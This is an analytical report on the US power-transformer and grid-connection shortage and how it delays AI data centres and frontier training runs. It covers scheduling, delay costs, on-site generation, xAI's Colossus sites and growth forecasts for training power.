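Standard designs would let factories build more transformers with the same workers. RMI counts more than 80,000 types in use. With fewer types, a factory could reuse its drawings, order parts in bulk and sell a cancelled unit to another customer. But standard units may not suit old substations, which have particular voltages and limited space. They can also waste steel and copper, as when a utility that needs 100 MVA buys a standard 120 MVA unit. Standard designs are therefore most practical for new substations, including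 those at data centres.

Building a public reserve of finished transformers during a shortage is a poor idea because the government's orders would lengthen the queue for everyone else. Gordon thinks a useful reserve would be very hard to create because so many transformers are custom-made, and recommends that small utilities join the industry's own sharing programmes. RMI suggests a virtual reserve, in which the government acts as an anchor buyer or a buyer of last resort. This would reassure manufacturers who fear a slump, but taxpayers could end up with transformers that nobody needs.

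Tariff relief is the quickest measure to enact. Gordon would lower tariffs on the metals and components that American factories buy, and support those factories with tax credits instead. But cheaper imported steel could hurt Butler Works, and lower tariffs on finished transformers could discourage investment in American plants. At first, relief would lower prices more than it would shorten waits, because many foreign factories have no spare capacity. The case for relief is still strong, because imports provide four-fifths of power transformers.

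Gordon also wants a second American supplier of grain-oriented steel. Another mill would reduce the damage from a fire or strike at Butler Works and might offer better grades. But it would take years to build, and the near-closure of Butler Works suggests the market may not support two mills in a slump. Gordon proposes using government purchases to sustain domestic production. Amorphous metal, an alternative core material with one American maker, could somewhat reduce demand for grain-oriented steel.

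The federal government has begun to act on a small scale. RMI reports that the Department of Energy received $375 million in January 2026 for domestic production of grid equipment. In April the Trump administration used the Defense Production Act to declare that production capacity was "dangerously limited." The act lets the government make purchase commitments and fund factories. Larger spending will depend partly on Congress.

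Charging data centres more would raise money but do little to reduce their demand for transformers. Gordon suggests withdrawing their tax breaks, raising their electricity rates and taxing their consumption. A tax of $10 per megawatt-hour on the example site's 1.17 terawatt-hours would raise about $12 million a year, or 0.6% of the $2 billion cost of the site without its chips. A company that would lose $3 million from a week's delay is unlikely to cancel a project over that tax. The revenue could help small utilities pay for equipment, but only new production or better use of existing transformers would shorten the queue. In the Johns Hopkins model, using sensors to get more from existing transformers removes about two-thirds of the transformer shortfall in the high-growth case, and utilities could start installing the sensors before any new factory opens.

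## How to schedule a site and get power sooner

Good planning can keep the national transformer queue from delaying a particular site, even though one developer can't shorten the queue. The developer can order earlier, buy from a different factory, open the site in stages, or generate power there until the grid is ready. AI chips bring in so much revenue that almost any of these options costs less than waiting, although some burden the neighbours.

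### How the longest chain sets the date

A data centre opens when the last thing it needs is ready. Tasks that must happen in order, such as delivering a transformer and then installing it, form a chain, and their durations add up. Separate chains can run at the same time, so the opening date depends on the one that finishes last, called the critical path. The site opens sooner only if that chain gets shorter. Every other chain has slack, which is how long it can slip without delaying the opening.

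The table lists the main chains for a large American site. The grid figures come from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. Foley & Lardner quotes the switchgear and distribution-transformer ranges from Terrapin Construction Group, a contractor that based them on its own purchasing in 2026.

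| Chain | Typical time (weeks) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Land and local permits | 26–52 | Planning assumption |
| Grid study and connection | 130–260 | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Power transformers | 128, plus 2–6 to install | Wood Mackenzie average; engineering value |
| Backup generators | 100–105 | Linesight |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 52–80 | Terrapin |
| Distribution transformers | 40–65 | Terrapin |
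| Building | 52–156 | Xie and colleagues; Song and colleagues |
| Cooling equipment | 26–40 | Linesight |
| Chips | 26–52 | Planning assumption |

Suppose the building for the 200 MW example site takes 104 weeks to construct, and the developer orders the transformers on the day work begins. With a 128-week lead time, the transformers arrive 24 weeks after the building is finished. With a 210-week lead time, they arrive 106 weeks after. Ordering them 24 weeks before work begins removes the first delay.

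Installation makes both delays slightly longer. If a crew needs four weeks to refit and test the transformers, the site can't take power until week 132, so to avoid a delay the developer has to order them 28 weeks before ground-breaking. Engineers then have to test the breakers, cooling and backup supply under load and start up the racks. If that takes 12 weeks, the chips begin useful work in week 144 instead of week 116. A developer who does the testing on rented generators while waiting for the transformers can recover most of those 12 weeks.

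The next table counts weeks from ground-breaking and includes the four weeks of installation.

| Case | Transformers installed | Grid connection ready | Delay after week 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered on the first day, 128-week wait | 132 | By 104 | 28 |
| Ordered on the first day, 210-week wait | 214 | By 104 | 110 |
| Ordered 28 weeks early, 128-week wait | 104 | By 104 | None |
| Ordered after a 52-week grid study, 128-week wait | 184 | By 104 | 80 |
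| Ordered on the first day, 128-week wait, four-year connection | 132 | 208 | 104 |

A developer can easily end up in the fourth case by being cautious. The utility's study sets the connection voltage, and a transformer designed for a 230 kV line can't be used on a 138 kV one, so a cautious developer waits for the study before ordering, which delays power by a year. In the last case, the transformers have 76 weeks of slack, so paying extra for faster delivery wouldn't bring power sooner.

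### Waiting for a grid connection

A developer who wants a large connection applies to the utility with a location, a size and a date. The utility's engineers then model the local grid on its worst days, with a major line or transformer out of service, to see whether the remaining equipment could carry the new load and hold the voltage steady. If it couldn't, they list the upgrades the grid needs, and the developer signs an agreement and usually pays a deposit. New substations and lines follow. The lines tend to take longest, because each needs a route, permits and the consent of many landowners.

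Xie and colleagues estimate that new generation and transmission take three to seven years, compared with one to two years for many data centres. According to The Next Web, connection queues in several major markets now exceed four years. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, has moved to speed up data-centre connections. That should help where paperwork is causing the delay, but the utility will still have to wait for equipment.

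Developers also lengthen the queue by applying for sites they may never build. Xie and colleagues favour rules that tie a project's place in the queue to milestones. Developers who had to show that they control the land or pay a larger deposit each year would have a reason to withdraw weak applications.

Local permits are also becoming riskier. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that American voters overwhelmingly rejected data-centre projects and initiatives in the 3 November elections. If a permit is refused, the developer can have to restart every chain of steps that depends on the location.

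### What a week of delay costs

Newkirk and colleagues value idle chips at $2.40 per GPU-hour, the H100 rental price from a market index. At that price, 100,000 GPUs earn about $40 million a week. Cleanview, an energy-data firm, estimates that AI data centres bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*). For a 200 MW site, that is $38 million to $46 million a week. The two estimates agree well, though Cleanview may have started from similar rental prices.

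The 28-week delay therefore costs the example site about $1.1 billion in revenue, and the 110-week delay about $4.4 billion. Financing the idle land and buildings costs $3 million a week, but these losses already include that amount because the revenue has to cover it.

Lost revenue overstates the damage if the owner can postpone buying the chips. Suppose each accelerator costs $50,000 with its share of the rack and lasts five years, and the owner's cost of capital is 8% a year. Owning the chips costs $27 million a week. An owner who avoids that expense, and about $2 million a week for electricity, loses roughly $12 million a week. The true figure is probably higher, because the newer chips in this example should rent for more than an H100. An owner whose chips have already arrived loses $40 million a week unless another site has room for them.

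Even $12 million is large compared with the cost of the three transformers, which would be about $15 million at an assumed $5 million each.

### Getting the transformers sooner

A developer can pay to reserve a factory slot before choosing a site and confirm the voltages later. Some already do this. If the deposit is 20%, the example site's developer risks $3 million to save up to 28 weeks. The reservation can go to waste if the utility offers a different voltage or the project loses its permit. A company with several planned campuses faces less risk, since it can use the slot for another site.

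Buying from abroad could save even more time. If an Asian factory delivers in 12 months, as Fayyaz suggests some can, and shipping takes eight weeks, the transformers would be in place by week 64. A 50% tariff would add $7.5 million, less than two days' rent on the chips. Getting the utility to approve the factory is harder than covering the tariff, and repairs take longer when the manufacturer is overseas. But US buyers normally import large transformers, so a developer who starts the approval process early has a good chance of getting approval.

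Some developers refurbish old transformers to use until new ones arrive, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*. A workshop dries or replaces the insulation, repairs the windings and fits new bushings. The higher losses of an old design matter little. At the example site, an extra 0.3% would waste 0.6 MW, or about $400,000 of electricity a year. But few used units have the right voltage and capacity, and an old transformer is more likely to fail, so it is better as a spare than as the only source of supply.

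Ordering smaller transformers gives a developer more factories to choose from. Five 55 MVA units could do the work of three 120 MVA ones, and Rystad Energy puts the minimum wait for units below 100 MVA at half that for larger ones. The developer has to pay for more breakers and foundations. At 230 kV, smaller units may not save any time, because they still need high-voltage bushings, which can take two years to get. This method works best where the utility can offer a lower voltage.

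### Opening with less than the full supply

The example site could run 57,000 accelerators with only one of its three transformers in place, earning about $23 million a week. Opening in phases requires little more than extra rounds of testing and precautions for building next to live equipment. Until the second transformer arrives, though, one fault can shut down the whole site. Phasing suits inference and smaller training jobs better than a single training run that needs all 100,000 chips.

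Taking over a site that already has power can remove the longest chain from the schedule. Former factories, retired power plants and cryptocurrency mines are the obvious candidates. Xie and colleagues report that Riot Platforms' mining campus in Corsicana, Texas, has 400 MW, twice what the example site needs. A mining hall would still need new cooling, networks and backup power, and its owner can charge a high price for a scarce connection. Most old factories have much less power than an AI site needs, so the buyer often gets a small connection early and has to expand it later.

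A developer may also get a connection sooner by agreeing to power cuts at peak hours. Many grids have spare capacity for most of the year and run short on a few very hot or cold days. Suppose the local grid can supply the example site's full 200 MW except for 100 hours a year, when it can supply only half. Switching off 50,000 accelerators for those hours costs $12 million a year in lost rent, about as much as the whole site would lose by waiting two more days for power. Batteries or backup generators could cover some of the cuts.

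This bargain doesn't help a site that is still waiting for a transformer. The hours when the grid is most strained also tend to cluster, so a heatwave might bring cuts on several consecutive afternoons, each of which would slow or pause a training run. Utilities also need proof that the site will cut its load when asked, since failing to do so in an emergency could cause a blackout.

### Generating power on the site

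On-site generation, usually from gas turbines, can replace a grid connection or power the site until one is ready. Large turbines are efficient but have long waits. GE Vernova had a backlog of 100 GW in early 2026 and expected at least 110 GW of orders and reservations by the end of the year, The Next Web reports, while Mitsubishi's order book stretched about five years. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years across turbine models. A large turbine ordered today could easily arrive after the grid connection is ready.

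A developer in a hurry therefore looks for small, rented or second-hand turbines. Smaller plants cost more to run. Newkirk and colleagues calculate 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour for plants of 10 to 20 MW, and much less for large plants that use the exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine. Fuel is still cheap compared with idle chips. If the example site drew its full 200 MW around the clock, it would spend about $135 million a year on gas, equal to between three and four weeks' rent on its chips. This assumes the study's Colorado gas price of $7.70 per million BTU and 10 million BTU burned per megawatt-hour.

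Power plants also need transformers. A plant that exports power at high voltage needs generator step-up transformers, which take even longer to arrive than power transformers. A plant that serves only the data centre can avoid the longest waits. In Newkirk and colleagues' design, transformers raise the generators' output from 13 to 19 kV up to 34.5 kV, the voltage the site already uses for its own cables. The developer needs high-voltage units only when the site connects to the grid.

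Xie and colleagues report that OpenAI's Abilene campus has both a grid connection and permits for about 360 MW of on-site turbines. At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants with a total capacity of about 2.26 GW, and Meta has agreed to cover their cost. Meta doesn't have to run a power company under this arrangement, but the campus's schedule depends on how fast conventional power plants can be built.

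Gas engines work like very large car engines and typically produce 2 to 20 MW each. They start quickly, and if one fails, the site loses only a little capacity. But a 200 MW site needs dozens of them, and they require more maintenance than turbines. In 2025 VoltaGrid announced a plan to supply 2,300 MW from gas engines to Oracle's data centres.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without a flame, so they are quiet and emit little of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog. They also produce direct current, which suits 800-volt designs. They cost more than engines, and their cells wear out and need replacing. Oracle agreed in 2025 to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which said it could power an entire data centre within 90 days. This manufacturer's promise would be much harder to keep for a 200 MW site.

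Solar panels with batteries need no fuel or pipeline, but they need a lot of land. One design by Newkirk and colleagues uses 447 MW of panels and 264 MW of batteries to supply a 65 MW load in southern California. Scaled up to a 200 MW load, it would need about 1,370 MW of panels on 5,700 acres, or 23 square kilometres. The panels must run the site and recharge the batteries during the day, and the system must keep the site powered through the longest cloudy spell. Power would cost 61 cents per kilowatt-hour at a foggy site in northern California, compared with 21 cents at a dry site in Colorado with nearly the same annual sunshine.

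### Whether speed makes solar the cheapest choice

Newkirk and colleagues argue that a developer should choose a power source mainly by how soon it can start. They modelled a site of 100,000 H100 GPUs at 4,317 points across the United States, using local weather, gas prices and electricity rates. The servers draw at most 106 MW. Cooling and a 5% margin raise the required power supply to about 131 MW. Each off-grid system has to meet the full load in at least 99% of hours.

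The study then adds the value of lost computing to the ordinary cost of energy:

adjusted cost = (construction + running costs + lost computing) ÷ energy delivered

The calculation discounts every term at 7% a year. The value of lost computing is the number of GPUs times the hours before the site opens times $2.40 per GPU-hour. This term dominates because an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses only about 1 kilowatt-hour each hour. Raising the electricity price by 10 cents per kilowatt-hour therefore adds about 10 cents to the cost of running a GPU for an hour, while leaving it idle for an hour costs $2.40. A year's delay costs $2.1 billion, equivalent to adding roughly 20 cents to the price of every kilowatt-hour the site will use over 25 years.

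| | Solar and batteries | Gas turbines | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed time to power | 24 months | 48 months | 30–60 months |
| Share of locations where it is cheapest | 85% | Almost none | 15% |
| Share if gas takes 36 months | 56% | 35% | 9% |

Solar comes out cheapest when the value of time is counted, despite its high energy cost. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, solar power costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour if the site uses direct current throughout, and 33 cents if it converts the power to alternating current. Grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents. If the value of time is left out, the grid is usually the cheapest source. Even with it included, the grid remains cheapest in places such as East Texas and Georgia, where prices are low and the wait is about three years.

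The study's broad finding that delay costs more than electricity is convincing, but the 85% figure is much less certain. Newkirk and colleagues used the waits of power plants that joined the grid between 2018 and 2023 because they lacked systematic data on how long large users wait for a connection. A data centre's wait could be longer now, or much shorter if the local substation has room. If the grid could connect a site in 24 months, solar would lose its advantage in most places.

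The $2.40 is also a rental price, and a developer who can postpone buying chips loses only the profit. That is about $1.20 per GPU-hour if an H100 costs $35,000 with its share of the server and the other assumptions stay the same. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that solar beats the grid at the median location only when a GPU-hour is worth more than $1.61, so at $1.20 the grid would be the better choice in more than half the country. Solar would still be better in the sunniest regions, where the threshold falls below $1.

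The comparison also covers only sites that keep one power source for life, but a developer can rent generators for two years and then switch to the grid. The modelled site uses about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year. At 55 cents per kilowatt-hour, twice the study's cost for a small gas plant, two years of rented power would cost about $870 million more than power at Houston's grid price. Solar at 27 cents would cost about $190 million a year more than grid power, which has a present value of $2.2 billion over 25 years. Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge that companies can use rented turbines for now, but expect the supply to run out if construction continues.

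Land is another difficulty, because the study assumes that developers can acquire thousands of acres without delay. It also gives empty desert the same weight as northern Virginia, where many developers want to build data centres. Some of the direct-current equipment isn't yet on sale at scale. Solar is a serious option for a developer in the Southwest who already has land, and it could be ready in the same 104 weeks as the example's building. Elsewhere, a temporary gas plant followed by a grid connection will usually make more financial sense.

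### How xAI powered Colossus

Elon Musk's company xAI followed that plan at Colossus, its first large site in Memphis, Tennessee. It took over a former Electrolux factory, which gave it a building and a small supply of power. MLGW (2025), the local utility, says the surrounding industrial park has significant utility infrastructure. The park's other tenants include a steel mill and a gas-fired power plant. According to Energy Central, xAI built the facility in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days.

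The factory's grid connection was far too small for 100,000 GPUs. DatacenterDynamics reported that the site had 8 MW at first and that the utility was preparing to raise this to 50 MW. xAI pledged $24 million for a new substation that would supply another 150 MW. At the H100's rental price, renting out 100,000 GPUs would bring in $24 million in about four days.

While the utility built the substation, xAI ran mobile gas generators. Initial reports listed 14 generators of 2.5 MW each, or 35 MW in total, and residents later saw more than 35 turbines, according to Tom's Hardware. The substation was in service by 1 May 2025, less than a year after xAI announced the project, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). Utility bills obtained by The Daily Memphian suggest that xAI fully connected to it in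 April (*From partial records to massive bills*).

Transformers ordered at the announcement would have arrived in autumn 2026, given the 2024 average wait of 120 weeks. The substation's transformers therefore probably came from stock, an existing order, or a supplier with a free slot, none of which another developer can count on.

xAI also installed 150 MW of Tesla's Megapack batteries and joined the utility's programme for reducing demand at peak hours. The batteries let it cut its draw from the grid without stopping the chips. About half of the operating turbines stayed to power the second phase until another 150 MW substation opened, which the Chamber expected in autumn 2025. In January of that year the utility had told Fortune (2025) that it couldn't say when, or whether, the extra load would come online. As late as August 2026, it was supplying less than 160 MW to xAI's two Memphis campuses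 combined, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). The second connection was evidently late or little used.

In *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, Owen (2026) summarises a CNBC report that xAI called its turbines temporary and installed them before it had the required permits. It later received permits for 15. Owen also writes that the data centre's changing load damaged turbines and forced xAI back to the grid. This account is second-hand, but rapid swings in demand are known to endanger turbines.

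### The larger gamble at Colossus 2

For its second Memphis campus, xAI chose a building close to a large substation and a gas-fired power plant, according to MLGW. It then bought a former Duke Energy power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, SemiAnalysis reports. Medium-voltage lines carry the power to the data centre, so it didn't need a high-voltage connection at the start.

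Regulators' emails showed 59 unpermitted turbines at the temporary plant, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. Gaffney reports that by July 2026 the state had counted 69 and the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 MW, close to nine times what the example site needs. By then SpaceX had bought xAI and made it part of a division called SpaceXAI. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* describes a satellite image from that month showing 720 Megapacks at the company's Memphis hub.

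Much of the harm has fallen on neighbours. Gaffney describes a constant drone that keeps children awake despite a $7 million sound wall. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued, calling the site an unpermitted power plant. The US Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. Nguyen (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* that, by the end of July, the company had agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027. The company still holds a state permit for 41 turbines totalling 1.2 GW, after opponents failed to overturn it.

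A company with less money or political support could have lost its power in the middle of a training run. A safer plan would get the air permits first and fit pollution controls, even if that took some months. The delay would cost a site like the example $12 million to $40 million a week, but a court-ordered shutdown could cost far more.

SpaceXAI is now moving Colossus 2 onto the grid. In August 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies the region, approved a load of more than 100 MW, and SpaceXAI agreed to build the lines and transformers itself. On 29 November Musk wrote that a 500 kV link would provide almost a gigawatt. Two days later The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the site had connected. Voltgrid News had found no TVA statement confirming the link or its size. If the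 link is already carrying power, SpaceXAI must have secured its transformers long before the August approval, because the reported connection came only 15 weeks later.

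## What the limits mean for frontier training runs

The power needed for the largest training runs has roughly doubled every year. Shortages of power equipment have delayed some AI sites by months, but through 2026 the largest sites still grew faster than the earlier trend. The risk is greater towards 2030, when a single run could need several gigawatts and power equipment factories may be unable to increase their yearly deliveries fast enough.

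### How fast training power has grown

A frontier training run uses about as much computation as the largest run to date. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the US electricity industry's research institute, estimates the power of such runs from what developers have disclosed about their chips. Peak power for training the ten largest models at any time grew by a factor of 2.1 a year over 15 years (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.3). OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW. About two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 at a site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW.

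Pilz and colleagues measured machines instead of training runs and found that the power draw of the leading machines doubled every year from 2019 to early 2025. The table splits both trends into yearly growth factors.

| Yearly growth factor | Training runs (EPRI) | Leading machines (Pilz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 4 (total operations) | 2.5 (peak speed) |
| Length of run | 1.26 | – |
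| Work per watt | 1.4 | 1.34 |
| Number of chips | – | 1.6 |
| Site power per chip | – | about 1.25 (calculated) |
| Power | 2.27 | 2.0 |

The training-run figures fit together as follows:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in work per watt)

With EPRI's numbers, the power drawn by a frontier training run grows by a factor of 2.27, which is the fourfold growth in computation divided by 1.26 for longer runs and 1.4 for better efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, more power accounts for 59% of the growth in computation, better efficiency for 24% and longer runs for 17%.

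About two-thirds of the growth in the machines' power came from using more chips, and the rest from more power per chip. Power per chip rose 25% a year, much faster than the 8.6% trend in top GPU ratings. The per-chip figure includes power for the rest of the site, and the leading machines went from 300 W chips to 700 W ones in those six years.

Developers can't rely much longer on extending training runs to limit the power they need. Many recent runs lasted about 100 days, and if run length grew 26% a year, runs would last 400 days within six years. EPRI cites earlier research that puts the useful maximum at 14 to 15 months, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer run. EPRI therefore expects run length to grow by only 10% to 20% a year, which raises its central forecast for power growth to 2.6 times a year. It forecasts that the largest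 run will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

The forecast doesn't model whether anyone can supply that much power. It also assumes that developers will keep quadrupling computation each year even if runs stop getting longer. EPRI acknowledges that developers might settle for slower growth, so the top of the range is a poor figure to plan around.

### How large the biggest sites were in late 2026

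In early November 2026 the largest AI site was Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had 946 MW and Abilene 824 MW. On 27 November Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and its count of B300 chips there from 330,000 to about 475,000 (*AI data centers updates*, 2026).

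Both leading sites are above the earlier trend, in which power doubled every year. The first Colossus needed about 300 MW in March 2025, so the trend gives about 950 MW by the end of November 2026. That figure includes cooling, while the new estimates cover only computing equipment. Any single estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 or more, but growth over a longer period has also been faster than the trend. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3 times a year.

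Site power is only an upper limit on the power of a training run, because an owner can divide a site among many jobs. The largest known run is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2, the biggest site, has the computing power of about 1.475 million H100s. If each H100-equivalent reaches 35% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a 100-day run on the whole site would perform about 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations, nine times as many as Grok 4's. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so growth of four to five times a year would put the largest run near that level at the end of 2026. Colossus 2 can still support that growth only if its owner gives the whole site to one run.

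The total computing capacity of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant. If chips do 1.34 to 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, the power needed for each quarter's new chips grows by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 a year. These figures can't show whether power is short, because they include chips stored in warehouses until electricity is available.

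The leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* expects this to continue in 2026, but warns that they may hold a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how fast the world adds chips and power.

### Why a delay differs from a cap

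A steady lead time delays capacity but doesn't change how fast it grows. If a company needs twice as much power every year and always receives it six months late, its capacity still doubles every year. The company can avoid the delay by ordering six months earlier.

A cap on yearly deliveries lowers the rate of growth. Suppose a company has 1 GW today and needs to double its capacity every year to reach 16 GW in four years. If everything arrives six months late, it will have about 11 GW by then. If it can add only 1 GW a year, it will have 5 GW, and its annual growth will fall from 100% in the first year to 25% in the fourth. Ordering earlier would help only if the company got equipment that would otherwise have gone to another buyer.

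Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing capacity adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Renting a few hundred chips takes almost no time, building a large data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Capacity that doubles every year grows tenfold in 3.3 years. If the extra lead time stretches that to 4.3 years, growth slows to about 1.7 times a year.

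Epoch AI's own projection is more pessimistic because the delays accumulate, moving a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. It also assumes that investors wait to see what one project earns before they pay for the next, and in 2026 companies often started the next one without waiting. But the projection covers all the computing capacity a company owns, so the rapid growth of the largest sites doesn't refute it.

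### Ordering for a site that doesn't exist yet

A buyer who orders transformers in time has to guess how much power it will need when they arrive. The table shows the power needed at delivery as a multiple of the power needed today.

| Growth in power needs | Order placed 128 weeks ahead | Order placed 210 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 5.5 times | 16 times |
| Doubles every ten months, like the record site | 7.7 times | 28 times |
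| 2.6 times a year, EPRI's central forecast | 10 times | 47 times |

A company that uses 200 MW for its largest training run today and expects that to double every year would have to order transformers for 1.1 GW if delivery takes 128 weeks, and for about 3.3 GW if it takes 210 weeks. Few boards would approve the larger order based only on a projected trend.

For transformers alone, though, the company should order too many rather than too few. Eleven 120 MVA units, including a spare, could supply a 1.1 GW campus and would cost $55 million at an assumed $5 million each. If the company's needs grow by only 1.6 times a year, it will need about 630 MW and seven transformers, so it will have spent $20 million on four it can't use yet. If they grow by 2.5 times a year, it will need 1.9 GW and will be 800 MW short. At the H100 rental price, leaving 800 MW of chips idle would lose the company about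 $160 million a week.

If several companies do this at once, their orders lengthen the queue for everyone, as other early orders already do.

### Few transformers for one run, many for the buildout

A 1 GW campus needs about 1,053 MVA of substation transformers at a power factor of 0.95. Nine 120 MVA units can supply that, with a tenth as a spare. Wood Mackenzie's forecast implies that the United States will add about 21.5 GW of data centres a year. That would require roughly 215 of these transformers a year if every site were a 1 GW campus, or about 320 if every site were the size of the 200 MW example. A single gigawatt training run therefore accounts for only 3% to 5% of annual demand for them.

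The owner of that run can afford to outbid almost anyone for those ten transformers. They would cost about $50 million, while Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $47.2 billion. A national shortage is therefore much more likely to delay ordinary data centres, small utilities and power plants than the largest training run.

In the forecasts, the largest training run still uses only a small share of total AI capacity. EPRI expects US AI data centres to grow from about 5 GW of capacity in 2025 to more than 50 GW in 2030, when the largest run might need 4 GW. Most of the rest would go to smaller runs, experiments and inference.

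Frontier developers still have reason to worry about that larger total, because inference revenue pays for the next training run. New power plants and transmission lines also need transformers, about 3.35 GVA for each gigawatt of generation at Yao and Dvorkin's ratios, and a developer can't easily get a utility's order filled sooner.

### Training across several sites

A company that can't get 1 GW in one place can spread a training run over several sites. Each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their updates so that the copies stay identical. EPRI reports that Google trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area. Google has also reportedly linked training clusters 15 to 50 miles apart.

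When a training run is split across sites, the volume of data they exchange is a bigger obstacle than the distance between them. Distance adds little delay, since a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 km of optical fibre, while one step of a large training run can take several seconds. But if a model has a trillion parameters and each update takes two bytes per parameter, a site has to send 2 terabytes per exchange. Sending that in four seconds requires a link of 4 terabits a second. Companies can build such links, but the links need a lot of fibre, and every site has to wait if one falls behind.

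Splitting a training run across sites can require more transformers, because every site needs its own spare. Five 200 MW sites with three 120 MVA units each need 15 in total, compared with ten for one 1 GW campus. But the company can use five modest grid connections that already exist, and can start with four of them if the fifth is late. Sites 15 miles apart can connect to different substations if one is full, but they probably draw on the same regional power plants. To get around a shortage of generation, the sites would have to be much further apart.

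Pilz and colleagues expect power limits to push more companies in this direction. They think a single 2 GW machine is feasible in 2028, but that a 9 GW machine in one place by 2030 would face severe problems with permits and equipment. If they are right, forecasters should pay more attention to a company's total power than to its largest campus.

### Evidence that power is slowing the buildout

In the best-known complaint, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips in its inventory that it couldn't plug in, and that this was already a problem. He blamed a lack of "warm shells", buildings with power and cooling ready for the chips, rather than chip supply. Transformers, grid connections or ordinary construction can all delay a shell, so his remark is good evidence that sites were a limit but weak evidence about transformers.

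By April 2026, the head of a cloud company was saying that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for", according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). This would be expected when buyers reserve power well ahead, and it doesn't show that their projects were late.

That spring, journalists reported that about half of the US data centres planned for 2026 would be delayed or cancelled, and blamed much of this on shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries. The figure appears to be the top of a range from Sightline Climate, a market research firm that expected 30% to 50% of the year's planned capacity to slip. It counts projects that open three months late together with projects that never open. Only about a third of the planned capacity was under construction at the time, so much of the rest had little chance of opening by December.

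Many announced projects would fail even if transformers were plentiful. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute tracks more than 350 proposed campuses above 100 MW and expects about half of them to go ahead, using 25% of the total power planned for all of them. If the successful projects are of average size, their owners will use about half the power they asked for. Speculative proposals and oversized requests probably explain much of the gap between planned and expected power use.

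Some analysts go further and treat electricity as the main limit. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls it "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, but this is the paper's premise, so it can't settle the question. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* offers firmer evidence about the grid. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028, and in 2025 PJM, which runs the largest US grid, couldn't buy enough future generating capacity.

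These forecasts concern power plants more than transformers, and they depend on how many proposed data centres the grid operators expect to be built. But they suggest that a developer who gets transformers on time could still face a grid without enough generation.

### What companies have delivered

The record of finished sites is better than the complaints suggest. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach 1 GW that year. If that means total site power, it corresponds to about 833 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2. By early November, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had passed that level, and Abilene was 9 MW short. Meta's Prometheus had 676 MW of IT power at the end of November. The forecast was too optimistic by months rather than years.

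Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 in 2026, close to the latest estimate of 1.475 million. Epoch AI once expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030 and now projects about 2,064 MW there by 2028. Stargate, OpenAI's network of sites, had 0.3 GW operating in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Seven months later, its Abilene site alone had more than twice that.

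Other sites have slipped. In June Epoch AI projected that Prometheus would reach a million H100-equivalents by 1 October. At the end of November it had about 770,000, although Epoch AI had also lowered its earlier estimates for the site. Epoch AI also projected in June that a QTS data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would open on 15 November with about 990,000 H100-equivalents, but its changelog shows no opening by 5 December.

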